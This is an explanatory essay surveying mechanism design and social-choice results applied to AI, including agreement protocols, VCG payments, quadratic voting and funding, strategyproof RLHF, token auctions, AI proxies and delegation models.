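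Finally, the menu of options is fixed. Suppose that A accepts only lotteries with at least 60% P, and B only those with at least 60% Q. The algorithm can establish that no lottery will satisfy both, but a new option worth 0.6 to each would. Choo and colleagues recommend changing the options in such cases, for example by adding safety measures. Whoever writes the menu can therefore create or prevent a deadlock.

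### Pleasing as many people as possible

If no lottery satisfies everybody, the official might look for the one that the most people accept. This is computationally hard even if she already knows everybody's values and minimums. Linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds a suitable lottery when every minimum must be met, but if some can go unmet, the official has to choose whom to leave out, and the number of possible groups doubles with each additional person.

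Choo and colleagues prove that finding the most widely accepted lottery is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many well-known problems that have none so far. One such problem is to find a group of a given size in a social network in which everyone is friends with everyone else. Suppose the group must have three people, and each person in the network is an option in the lottery. A large bloc of stakeholders refuses any lottery that gives a single option more than a third. One further stakeholder per option accepts only if that option gets at least a third, and one per friendship accepts only if the two friends' options get at least two thirds between them. The official does best by giving three options a third each. She gets six acceptances beyond the bloc's only if those three people are all friends, so finding the most widely accepted lottery would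 also find the group. A computer can try every group of three, but the number of groups grows enormously as the required size increases.

This proof needs many options because it makes every member of the network an option. With three options and 100 people, the people's limits divide the triangle of lotteries into at most 5,051 regions, and a computer could check every region, edge and corner.

### Agreement between people and AI systems

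People may reject a proposal because they are wrong about its effects, and exchanging information might then remove the objection. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as an exchange of this kind. *N* agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on *M* objectives, such as harmlessness or privacy. Objective *j* is a function *f<sub>j</sub>* that gives each of *D* possible situations a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different information about which situation they are in, and may also have different priors, the beliefs they held before receiving any information. They agree when, for every objective *j* and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

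*P(|E<sub>i</sub>[f<sub>j</sub>] − E<sub>k</sub>[f<sub>j</sub>]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ*

Here *E<sub>i</sub>[f<sub>j</sub>]* is the score that agent *i* expects, *ε* is now the largest difference allowed, and *δ* limits the chance of exceeding it.

The approach extends Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that rational people with the same prior can't knowingly hold different estimates of the same quantity. Nayebi's protocol takes one objective at a time. The agents take turns announcing the score they expect, and after each announcement the others rule out situations in which that agent would have announced something else. Their beliefs become compatible with a common prior after at most on the order of *N*<sup>2</sup>*D* messages. They adopt that prior and continue until their estimates are close enough. Covering all objectives takes at most on the order of *MN*<sup>2</sup>*D* + *M*<sup>3</sup>*N*<sup>7</sup>/(*ε*<sup>2</sup>*δ*<sup>2</sup>)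 messages.

Nayebi also proves that in some cases every protocol must exchange at least on the order of *MN*<sup>2</sup> log(1/*ε*) bits. For protocols that first build a common prior in this way, and in which each bit shifts beliefs only gradually, this lower bound can rise to order *MN*<sup>2</sup>(*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)), where *ν* measures how far apart the priors are. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable".

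The formula supports a weaker conclusion. The floor is proportional to *M*, so each extra value adds to the number of bits required, but there is no maximum number of values. For one person and one AI system with *ε* = 0.01, 20 values would take about 530 bits if the omitted constant is 1. At a minute per bit, that is about nine hours of questions. A million values would take about 27 million bits. Two computers could exchange that many in seconds, but a person would need about 220 working years. The floor grows exponentially only if the number of values does, for example if every situation in a complex environment needs its own objective.

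Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a short list of values, and suggests corrigibility, which roughly means that people can correct a system or switch it off. A short list would take less work to agree on, but the theorem doesn't show which values to leave off.

All these bounds assume unlimited computing power. For agents that have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, Nayebi gives an example with two agents, one objective and tolerances of 1/2, in which the bound on the number of steps exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This is only an upper bound for one protocol, but rare events create a lower bound for protocols of this type. If the agents' priors differ by only one part in a million, the protocol may have to draw about a million samples before any agent sends a message. Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the situations where errors would be most dangerous.

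### Shared evidence and different values

Nayebi's agents can start with different beliefs, but each *f<sub>j</sub>* is the same function for all of them. In the first version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), the agents align on a function that the human already prefers. That makes sense for one person and her AI assistant, but with several people, somebody first has to decide whose function to use.

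Suppose A and B disagree about whether a chatbot should give medical advice. A thinks 1% of its answers would cause harm, and B thinks 10%. They compare their evidence and settle on 3%. A may still accept that risk for the sake of people who can't see a doctor, while B does not. Neither lacks information, so further messages won't necessarily bring them closer. The model would fit better if both believed the question had a right answer and treated each other's opinions as evidence about it, but people often don't argue about values that way.

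One could instead make A's value for medical advice one objective and B's value another. Agreement would then be easy, because if A knows her own value and reports it truthfully, she can tell everybody what it is to within 1% in a single message of about seven bits. Nayebi's floor therefore doesn't measure how much communication it takes to elicit values that people already know. Once everybody knows what A and B want, they still have to decide what the chatbot will do, by a vote, a veto or a sum of values.

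But evidence can make a veto easier to avoid. Suppose B values P at only 0.2 because he overestimates how often P makes mistakes. If test results raised that value to 0.5, he would accept any lottery with at least 40% Q, and the official could increase P's share from 29.7% to 47.5% with everybody's consent. If the tests instead lowered his value for P to 0, P's share could be at most about 24%.

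## Theorems on false reports and payments

The earlier theorems count queries and bits on the assumption that people answer honestly, but a person can gain by lying. In the example of a lottery over three versions of a chatbot, C would accept any lottery that gave version R a probability of at least 12.5%. If she had claimed to need 20%, the official could still have satisfied A and B, and the lottery's value to C would have risen from 0.30 to 0.36. A claim of 30% would have backfired, because no lottery would then have satisfied all three.

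Asking only for a vote doesn't remove the temptation to misreport. Suppose five people choose between P, Q and R, and the official breaks ties alphabetically. Two vote for P and two for Q. The fifth likes R best, then Q, then P. If she votes for R, P wins on the tie-break, so she does better by voting for Q, which then wins.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about rules that use everybody's rankings to choose a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins.

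Under every other rule, with at least one set of rankings, somebody can gain by lying. That person may not notice the opportunity. The fifth voter above, for example, has to know that P and Q are tied.

A designer can escape the theorem by dropping one of its conditions. With two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. With more than two, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof if the options lie on a line, such as levels of caution for a chatbot, and each person likes a level less the further it is from her favourite. Somebody who wants more caution than the median can't raise the median by naming an even higher level.

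Letting a rule choose by lottery helps less. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies Gibbard's 1978 extension of the theorem to AI systems that learn from several people. Even with lotteries, a strategyproof rule has to be a random mixture of rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one person choose from a menu. Adopting the favourite option of a randomly drawn voter is strategyproof, but it ignores everyone who isn't drawn.

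### Charging people for changing the result

The remaining way out is money. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, asks everybody for dollar values, picks the option with the highest total, and charges each person for the loss that her presence causes the others. If *x\** is the chosen option, person *i* pays

*max<sub>x</sub> (sum of the others' values for x) − (sum of the others' values for x\*)*

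Suppose A, B and C share an AI system and choose between versions P and Q. The table shows how much more each values P than Q, in dollars.

| Person | Value of P over Q | The others' total for P over Q | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +50 | −30 | 30 |
| B | +30 | −10 | 10 |
| C | −60 | +80 | 0 |

P wins because the values add up to +20. Without A, Q would have won and the other two would have been better off by 30 in total, so A pays 30. Without B, Q would also have won and the other two would have been better off by 10 in total, so B pays 10. C pays nothing because P would have won without her.

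A's report affects whether P wins but not the price she pays if it does. That price is 30 and P is worth 50 to her, so she wants P to win. Any report above 30 makes P win at the same price, and with a report below 30 she would miss a gain of 20. C could block P by claiming a loss of more than 80, but she would then pay 80, the amount the others would lose, to avoid a loss of 60. In general, a person's own value minus her payment equals the total value to everybody minus an amount she can't influence. The official maximises the reported total, so an honest report leads the official to maximise her value minus her payment.

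### What happens to the 40 dollars

The official has collected 40 and would like to give it back. But if the three get equal shares, each gains when the others pay more. B's payment is 60 minus whatever A reports. If A reports 31 instead of 50, P still wins and A still pays 30, but B now pays 29. The total collected rises from 40 to 59, and A's share rises from 13.33 to 19.67. If B reasons the same way and reports 11, support for P falls to 42 and Q wins.

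A refund doesn't encourage false reports if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. For instance, the official could give each person a third of what she would have collected without that person. That would return 10 to A, 16.67 to B and nothing to C. But if the values were +50, +50 and −50, the mechanism would collect nothing and the same formula would require refunds totalling 33. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, when people may hold any values, no payment rule can always select the best option, make honesty everybody's best choice and balance the budget.

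If an outsider keeps the 40, A and B each end up 20 better off than with Q, and C ends up 60 worse off. Together they lose 20 compared with choosing Q, because the payment used to get honest answers is larger than the gain from the better choice. This loss matters less in large groups, where one person rarely changes the result and payments are usually small.

VCG also protects only against people who lie alone. If P is worth only a dollar each to A and B, they could both claim it is worth 100. P would still win if either claim were removed, so neither would pay anything.

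### Dollars as votes

C bears the whole loss and gets no compensation. That may be acceptable if a dollar means the same to everybody. Suppose instead that A is so rich that a dollar matters a tenth as much to her as to B or C. Measured in B's and C's dollars, A's 50 is worth 5, and Q would be better by 60 to 35. Fickinger and colleagues similarly note that in voting systems where people pay to show how much they care, willingness to pay is hard to link to utility when wealth is unequal. An official who knew everybody's income could weight the bids, but choosing the weights would require the judgement about a common scale that using dollars seemed to avoid.

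Moral objections are even harder to price. C may oppose P because it would help police identify journalists' sources. Her 60 then measures what she can afford to spend on preventing a wrong to somebody else. If she refuses on principle to name a price, the mechanism gives her objection zero weight. Payments therefore suit computing time better than decision rights over what an AI system may do to people.

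### Bargaining over something one side owns

Payments can also fail to balance when one side can refuse to trade. Suppose a hospital owns a year of computing time that is worth 40 to it and 60 to a university. To make both report honestly, VCG charges the university 40, the hospital's loss, and pays the hospital 60, the university's gain, so an outsider has to supply the missing 20.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can secure every trade that would benefit both a buyer and a seller if their values are private and independent, the possible ranges of those values overlap, either side may refuse to take part, and nobody subsidises the deal. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible rule trades only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. This captures about 84% of the possible gains.

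A sealed-bid sale at the midpoint of the two prices can achieve this. In one equilibrium, the university offers 48.3 and the hospital asks for 51.7. To get a better deal, the university has offered less than its true value and the hospital has asked for more than its own, so they don't trade, although a deal at 50 would have left both better off.

The result depends on who owns the computing time at the start. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that if the parties own roughly equal shares of an item and their values for it come from the same distribution, a rule can, without a subsidy, give the whole item to whoever values it most. Each party may end up either buying or selling, so overstating and understating its value are both risky. This is a reason, apart from fairness, to divide tradable AI benefits equally at first.

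### Extra messages

Honesty can also require more communication. Suppose A and B each value a server at a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023. To find out who values it more, A can report her value in 10 bits and B can reply with one bit to indicate whether his is higher. If A wins, charging her B's value would remove her reason to lie, but B's reply doesn't reveal that value. *The communication cost of selfishness* (Fadel and Segal, 2009) uses a case like this to show that no payments based on such a short exchange would keep A honest if she knew B's value.

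Little extra questioning is needed when the aim is to maximise welfare. After finding the best option, the official can ask each person what it is worth to her and pay her the total of the others' answers, or charge her if the total is negative. In the example with P and Q, the official charges A 30 and B 10 and pays C 80. Everyone then wants the total value to be as high as possible, but the official spends a net 40 instead of collecting 40.

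Other aims can require far more communication. Fadel and Segal describe a manager with a private goal and an expert who knows how to achieve each possible goal but has preferences of his own. The manager could simply name the goal and let the expert answer, but the expert could then steer the manager towards what he prefers. He has no reason to lie if he doesn't know the goal, so the manager must keep it private and have him describe what he knows about every possible goal. With 1,024 possible goals and a one-bit answer for each, the exchange would grow from 11 bits to more than 1,000.

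Making honesty the best choice never requires more than this exponential growth in communication. A conversation of at most *b* bits can always be replaced by an honest one of at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> − 1 bits, plus suitable payments, because people can submit in advance what they would say at every point. Fadel and Segal didn't know whether honesty could require this much communication when it has to remain the best choice even for somebody who knows the others' values. In *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2020), Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues constructed two-person problems in which it does. They also found problems in which communication has to grow exponentially again if honesty must be best even when the other person lies.

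The first examples relied on values with unlimited precision, which no questionnaire records. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* (2021) gives a case without that flaw, in which a seller tries to maximise revenue from a buyer who wants one of *n* goods. A randomised exchange on the order of log *n* bits is enough if the buyer is honest, but keeping the buyer even approximately honest takes exponentially more bits. These problems are specially built, but they show that a designer can't always find a short procedure for honest people and add payments afterwards.

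### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is a simpler way to charge for influence. Anyone may cast *v* votes for or against a proposal at a cost of *v*<sup>2</sup>, so the first vote costs 1, the second 3 and the third 5. After *v* votes, the next small fraction of a vote costs money at a rate of 2*v* per vote, and a person keeps buying until that rate equals the value of another vote to her. If everybody believes that each vote has the same chance *p* of changing the result, a person with a stake of *s* stops when 2*v* = *ps*.

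With *p* = 0.2, A, B and C would cast 5, 3 and 6 votes and pay 25, 9 and 36. P would win by 8 to 6. Each person's votes are proportional to her stake, so the total tracks welfare. If each vote cost the same, somebody with twice the stake might buy every vote she could afford.

The assumption that everyone has the same chance of being decisive wouldn't hold for three people, but it is more plausible in a large electorate. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl showed that, under their assumptions, the outcome approaches the efficient one as the population grows, even if people don't know one another's values.

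An official can give everyone the same number of voting credits instead of charging money for votes, which stops the rich from buying more. The way a person spends credits shows how much they care about one issue compared with the others on the ballot, but someone for whom every issue is vital gets no more credits than someone mildly interested in all of them.

Both versions reward fake identities. A person who spends 36 credits gets 6 votes. If she splits them evenly across four accounts, each can buy 3 votes and she gets 12. Using *k* accounts multiplies her votes by √*k*. Collusion has the same effect. Six friends who care little about an issue can cast one vote each for 6 credits in total, while a keen voter would spend 36 to cast six.

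### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding uses the same idea for things that many people benefit from, such as free software. People contribute to a project, and a sponsor tops up their contributions *c<sub>i</sub>* until the project has

*F = (√c<sub>1</sub> + √c<sub>2</sub> + … + √c<sub>n</sub>)<sup>2</sup>*

*Some thoughts on quadratic funding* explains this with squares. Each contribution is the area of a square, and the project gets the area of a larger square whose side is the sum of the smaller squares' sides. If one person gives $4, the project gets $4. If four people give $1 each, it gets $16, of which the sponsor pays $12.

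The formula reduces free-riding. If person *i* gives one more dollar, the project gains √*F*/√*c<sub>i</sub>* dollars, so she stops when the project's next dollar is worth √*c<sub>i</sub>*/√*F* to her. These fractions sum to 1 across all contributors. The project's next dollar is therefore worth one dollar to the group, which is the condition for efficient funding.

But contributors have to know what the others will give. Freitas and Maldonado (2022) show in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* that the mechanism is efficient when everyone knows everyone's preferences, and otherwise only in what they call knife-edge cases. Suppose A values *F* thousand dollars of funding at 8 ln *F*, and B values it at either 3 ln *F* or 24 ln *F*, with equal probability. Only B knows which. In equilibrium, A gives $4,000, while B gives $1,000 if his value is low and $16,000 if it is high. The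 project therefore gets $9,000 if B's value is low, when $11,000 would be best, and $36,000 if it is high, when $32,000 would be best.

A's uncertainty does no harm if everybody's value is a personal constant multiplied by √*F*. Each person's best contribution then doesn't depend on anyone else's. The mechanism isn't efficient for other values in the same family of curves, where everybody has the same curvature. It also fails whenever people are unsure whether the project deserves any money.

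The welfare loss in the two-person example is about 1% or less, but Freitas and Maldonado estimate larger losses with more people and with more uncertainty about contributions. Quadratic voting shares a formula with this mechanism but improves as the electorate grows.

The amount the sponsor must pay is a more immediate limit. When 100 people give $1 each, the project is due $10,000 under the formula, so the sponsor owes $9,900. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) finds that the matching money needed rises fastest for projects with many equal contributions, and that sponsors' funds run out early in funding rounds. The person running a project could also give $1 from each of 100 accounts and keep the $9,900. Gitcoin, one of the main platforms to use the method, therefore describes it in the explainer *quadratic funding* as dependent on outside systems for checking identities.

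### Annotators who exaggerate

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback usually assume that annotators answer honestly. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who care about the finished model and choose their answers to influence it. In their model, each annotator scores a response by weighting its known features, and the developer estimates these weights from the annotator's comparisons between responses.

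In one of their examples, the first annotator cares only about one feature, say detail, and the second only about another, say caution. Response *a* has 1/2 of each, and response *b* has 3/4 of the detail and no caution. If both annotators compare the responses honestly, *a* wins with a welfare of 1. But if the first annotator answers as though she disliked caution as much as she likes detail, the estimated welfare of *a* falls to 1/2 and *b* wins with 3/4. Her value rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second annotator's falls from 1/2 to 0.

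A single liar can do much greater damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one annotator brings welfare close to zero by exaggerating her interest in a feature that nobody really cares about. Annotators can also manipulate an existing method designed to help the worst-off among them.

They then prove that a strategyproof method, under which no annotator can gain by lying, can in the worst case achieve only 1/*k* of the best welfare with *k* annotators. With 100 annotators, that is 1%, and more data doesn't help. The proof treats each possible response as a candidate in an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the method must either follow one annotator's preferences, which all the others may disagree with, or choose between two fixed responses that may be worthless to everyone.

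To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, for example by adding caution without losing detail. The two-annotator example does not meet this assumption. Their algorithm estimates each annotator's weights with a margin of error, takes the median weight for each feature, and selects the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. If three annotators' true caution weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the third reports 10 instead, the average rises from 0.53 to 3.57 but the median stays at 0.5.

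An annotator can still gain a little because the estimates contain errors. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per annotator, her gain is at most of order √(*d*/*n*), if the comparisons cover the possible behaviours well. The loss in welfare is at most of order

*√(d/k) + k√(d/n)*

If we ignore constants and logarithms, an annotator can gain at most about 0.1 by lying when there are 10 features and each annotator makes 1,000 comparisons. But with 100 annotators, each must make 10 million comparisons before the second term of the welfare bound falls to 0.1. Adding annotators shrinks the first term, but each must then make more comparisons to keep the second from growing. Actual losses may be much smaller than this bound.

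The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If the developer can turn each feature fully up or down and the estimates are exact, the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on every feature. The welfare bound holds because, in the model, the median approaches the average as the number of annotators grows. It would not do so for the 51 people who slightly prefer cautious rules and the 49 who strongly prefer permissive ones, because the median falls among the 51.

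### Payments for honest comparisons

A planner who can pay people can keep more of that information. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) study people who can't state their costs in dollars but can compare two options. In their application, households say which of two changes to their electricity use would be easier. The planner chooses informative pairs, estimates each household's costs from its answers, and applies VCG to the estimates. The same method could divide computing time among laboratories that find it easier to compare two schedules than to price either one.

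After *K* comparisons per person, nobody can gain more than an amount of order *d*/√*K* by lying, where *d* is the number of features. Total cost exceeds the minimum by at most that amount per person. Halving these bounds takes four times as many comparisons. The number of comparisons needed doesn't depend on how many allocations are possible, but *K* must exceed *d*(*d* + 1)/2, so 10 features require at least 56 comparisons per person. An honest person is also no longer guaranteed to cover her costs, because errors in the estimates can make her payment slightly too low.

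The guarantee also assumes that the planner knows how consistently each person chooses. If one laboratory's answers are twice as consistent as the planner believes, its costs will look twice as large as they are. Comparisons without prices can't distinguish greater consistency from higher costs, but the payments depend on which it is.

People may also know private facts that matter to everybody else. A nurse might know both how much she wants a medical chatbot and how often it misleads patients. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) show in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* that payments based only on reports can't always produce the efficient result in such cases. They propose choosing the outcome from the reports but setting the payments after later data, such as users' clicks, come in. Honest reporting is then exactly optimal if the data reveal the facts completely, and nearly optimal if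 there are enough data and people's values are well behaved. This method delays the payments and adds the cost of measuring something that tracks the truth.

### Bidding for the next word

An auction can also combine several AI systems into one. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes a token auction in which each bidder supplies a language model and a bid. For each token, the auction averages the models' probabilities for what should come next, weighted by the bids, and draws the token from the result.

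*Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025) gives an example in which the text so far is "Mechanism Design for". For the next word, the first model gives "Large" a probability of 80% and "Generative" 20%, the second gives "Large" 100%, and the third gives "Generative" 100%. With bids of 1, 2 and 2, the average probability of "Large", weighted by bid, is (0.8 + 2)/5, or 56%.

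Under a rule modelled on the second-price auction, a bidder pays the lowest bid that would still have produced the token she prefers, given a random number the auction draws first. Suppose the number is between 0 and 1, and the auction chooses "Generative" whenever the number is below that word's share. If the number is 0.25, the third bidder could have bid as little as 0.73 and still got "Generative", so she pays 0.73 rather than her full bid of 2.

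The auction needs very little information from bidders. They never have to value every possible text, which Dütting and colleagues consider an unrealistic demand. But the auction discourages lying only in the bids and assumes that the models are genuine. The first bidder's true target for "Large" is 80%, and she could raise the word's share from 56% to 60% by supplying a model that always outputs it. Dütting and colleagues think bidders can't usefully manipulate probabilities one token at a time, but a bidder who can train a model to exaggerate her preferences might be able to.

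Without values for whole texts, the auction can't guarantee the highest welfare either. Its main use is advertising, where giving more space to the highest bidder is normal. Duetting and Zuo also suggest that a company's stakeholders could write a joint report through their models. In that case, bids would give the richest stakeholder the most influence over the text.

### Preferences shown through work

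An AI system could learn people's preferences by watching what they do instead of asking them. In a multi-principal assistance game, people first work on their own, and the system infers their preferences from this work, then acts to maximise their total welfare. Someone who expects this may work in a way that misleads the system. Fickinger and colleagues show that, for a widely used family of learning methods, a computer can quickly find the most useful misleading behaviour, so the calculation is not hard enough to prevent manipulation.

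Caring about their work for its own sake can keep people honest. Suppose three people vote on three tasks by each doing one. The AI system then performs the winning task, with ties broken at random. A values the tasks at 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and the other two people choose her second and third favourites, one each. If A chooses her favourite, each task has an equal chance of winning and her expected value is 1/3. If she chooses her second favourite, it wins and she gets 0.40.

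If A also keeps the value of the task she does herself, being honest is worth 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88 to her, and misleading is worth 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. Among all sets of three values that sum to 1, the share for which a voter could gain by misleading falls from a third to a ninth.

If values are whole numbers up to *M* and people give their own work more than *M* times the weight of the AI system's action, nobody gains by misleading the system. With values up to 10, people must give their own work more than 10 times the weight. That may hold when a team does most of a job before the system finishes it, but not when a weekend of work trains a system that people will use for years. Pranksters who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist remarks in 2016 gave up almost nothing by misleading it.

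The method also takes time. In another version of the game, from *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the system decides at each step whether to act or to let one of the people take control. A person in control does what suits her rather than what is best for the group, so every step spent learning reduces welfare.

### People and their AI proxies

An AI proxy could answer hundreds of questions that its owner has no time for, but the owner still has to decide what to tell it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people whose proxies settle a joint decision by averaging their positions. The people can't lie to their proxies, but they can hold back information. A proxy's position is an average of its owner's true preference and a default based on the general population, and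 it moves towards that preference as the owner reveals more.

Suppose the default is 0 and revealing a share *s* of the relevant information costs −ln(1 − *s*), the formula Chen and colleagues use in their simulations. Each person's loss is this cost plus the squared distance between the decision and her preference. If A and B both want 3, each reveals two thirds, relying partly on the other to explain, and the proxies choose 2, which neither wants. If A wants 3 and B wants −3, each reveals eight ninths, because staying silent would let the other pull the decision away. The proxies then choose 0, as A and B would have in person.

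Nobody in the model reveals everything, but that follows from the assumption that doing so would take infinite effort. A more informative result is that people who agree save effort but get a worse decision, while people in conflict put more effort into explaining themselves and get the decision they would have reached anyway.

Using proxies is worthwhile here if taking part in person would cost each person more than about 2.1 when they agree or 2.2 when they disagree. Cheaper or more capable proxies encourage people to reveal more and can lower these thresholds. With proxies, a person whose preferences are close to the default may also get a better result than she would in person, at the expense of someone with unusual preferences.

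If people can lie, averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate. If B's proxy reports −3 honestly, A could tell hers that she wants 9, and the average would be exactly 3. B could then report −15 to bring the average back to −3, and the averaging rule would not stop them from escalating further. With three or more people, a designer could have the proxies adopt the median position instead. This removes the reason to exaggerate but, like the median of annotators' weights, ignores how far away the other positions are.

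## Theory of handing over the decision instead of asking

In all the methods so far, people send information about their values to an official, who then decides. The official could instead let whoever has the information make the decision. If each school sets how much homework help its chatbot gives, no school has to report its views on homework, and none can gain by misreporting them.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central economic planning because the facts a planner needs are scattered among separate people. Many of these facts concern passing circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship, and statistics lump such cases together and lose the details that matter. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must decide, but added that this man knows too little about everybody else. Prices help with this. When tin becomes scarce, its users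 don't need to know why. They need to know only that others now want it more, which they learn from its higher price.

A laboratory that shares a computing cluster could respond to a price for busy hours in the same way. But a user who picks a chatbot's rules sees no price for the trouble his choice causes strangers. Hayek's argument therefore supports handing over control of computing time more strongly than control of a chatbot's rules.

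### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows nothing about a subordinate's proposal will usually approve it, because anything she picked herself would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the manager has the formal right to decide.

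In their model, a principal learns which projects are good with probability *E*, and her agent does so with probability *e*. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average. Leaving out the cost of investigating, she expects

*EB + (1 − E)eαB* if she keeps formal authority, and *eαB + (1 − e)EB* if she gives it to the agent.

Suppose a software company must decide whether to let a hospital set the rules for the hospital's chatbot, with *E* = 0.3, *e* = 0.4 and *α* = 0.8. The company expects 52% of *B* if it keeps control and 50% if it hands control over and *e* stays the same. But the hospital's staff have more reason to investigate if the company can't overrule them. If *e* rises to 0.6 as a result, the company expects 60% of *B*. Handing over control is better for the company if it raises *e* above about 0.45.

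*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI. A system that drafts the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on every decision. An AI proxy could acquire it in the same way if the person it votes for approves all its votes because she has no time to check them.

### Asking somebody with an interest in the answer

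*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a decision-maker can learn from an informed party who wants something slightly different. Suppose the best level of caution for the hospital's chatbot is *ω*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the hospital knows *ω*. If the company sets the level at *y*, its loss is (*y* − *ω*)<sup>2</sup>. The hospital worries more about lawsuits and wants *ω* + *b*, so its loss is (*y* − *ω* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>. The hospital can send any message without penalty, and the company can't check it.

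With *b* = 0.1, the company can't take an exact report at face value. If it did, a hospital with a best level of 0.4 would report 0.5 to get the level it wants. In equilibrium, the hospital reveals only which of several intervals contains *ω*. Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so there is room for two here, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The company sets the midpoint, 0.15 or 0.65. A hospital at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, and every other hospital prefers the midpoint of its own interval. With *N* intervals, the company's average loss is

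*1/(12N<sup>2</sup>) + b<sup>2</sup>(N<sup>2</sup> − 1)/3*

The first term is the loss with *N* equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the bias makes them unequal. The total here is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the company always chose 0.5 without asking. The hospital's message contains a single bit. A longer questionnaire wouldn't help, because the company couldn't believe the extra detail.

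The company may not learn even that much, because models of this kind always have another equilibrium in which the adviser says nothing useful and the decision-maker ignores him (*Optimally Biased Expertise*, 2022). A neutral mediator could lower the loss slightly, to *b*(1 − *b*)/3, or 0.030, by adding random noise to the hospital's report, according to a formula in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026).

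### Letting the hospital decide

If the hospital sets the level itself, it chooses *ω* + *b* and the company loses *b*<sup>2</sup>, or 0.010, which is less than a third of its loss after a report. The hospital also does better, because it gets exactly what it wants instead of losing an average of 0.041 after a report.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal should prefer delegating to asking unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. In the hospital example, this follows from the formula above. With two or more intervals, (*N*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the second term is at least *b*<sup>2</sup>, the loss from delegating. Useful reports become impossible once *b* reaches 0.25, but delegation still beats guessing until *b* is about 0.29. Beyond that, the company does better to choose 0.5 without consulting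 anybody.

The company's uncertainty matters as much as the conflict. If the company knew that *ω* lay within a range 0.2 wide, choosing the middle of that range would lose only 0.003, while delegation with *b* = 0.1 would still lose 0.010. A company that knows its customers well therefore has less to gain by letting them decide.

The company can also delegate within limits. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the company's best rule without payments, even when lotteries are allowed, is to let the hospital choose any level up to 1 − *b* (for *b* up to 0.5). With *b* = 0.1, the cap of 0.9 binds when *ω* is between 0.8 and 1. Because *ω* averages 0.9 over that range, the cap equals the company's best guess of *ω* when it binds.

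| How the level is chosen | Average loss to the company, *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company picks 0.5 without asking | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Company decides after the most informative report | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Company decides after the best mediated report | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.083 |
| Hospital decides freely | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
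| Hospital decides, with a cap of 1 − *b* | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

With *b* = 0.3, letting the hospital choose freely is worse than guessing, but letting it choose under a cap is much better than either. A large conflict of interest is therefore a reason to try setting limits before taking the decision back.

A principal can also limit delegation by keeping a veto. Dessein found that this typically hurts the principal unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this with a model in which a veto beats delegation if it makes the agent drop low-quality proposals he would otherwise carry out, and if such proposals are common enough. When the decision is yes or no, the choice between asking and delegating may not matter. In the model of *Accept or Reject*, an uninformed principal who gets useful advice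 ends up with the same outcome as one who delegates.

AI systems may also be more forthcoming than the equilibrium predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the role of the biased adviser. Most of the models announced *ω* + *b*, and a receiver who knows *b* can subtract it to recover *ω*. With *b* = 0.12, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. If hospitals answered through AI proxies that behaved this way, asking would beat delegating. But when the researchers told the models how many intervals to use, those built for step-by-step reasoning named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, so they could be vague if an owner wanted them to be.

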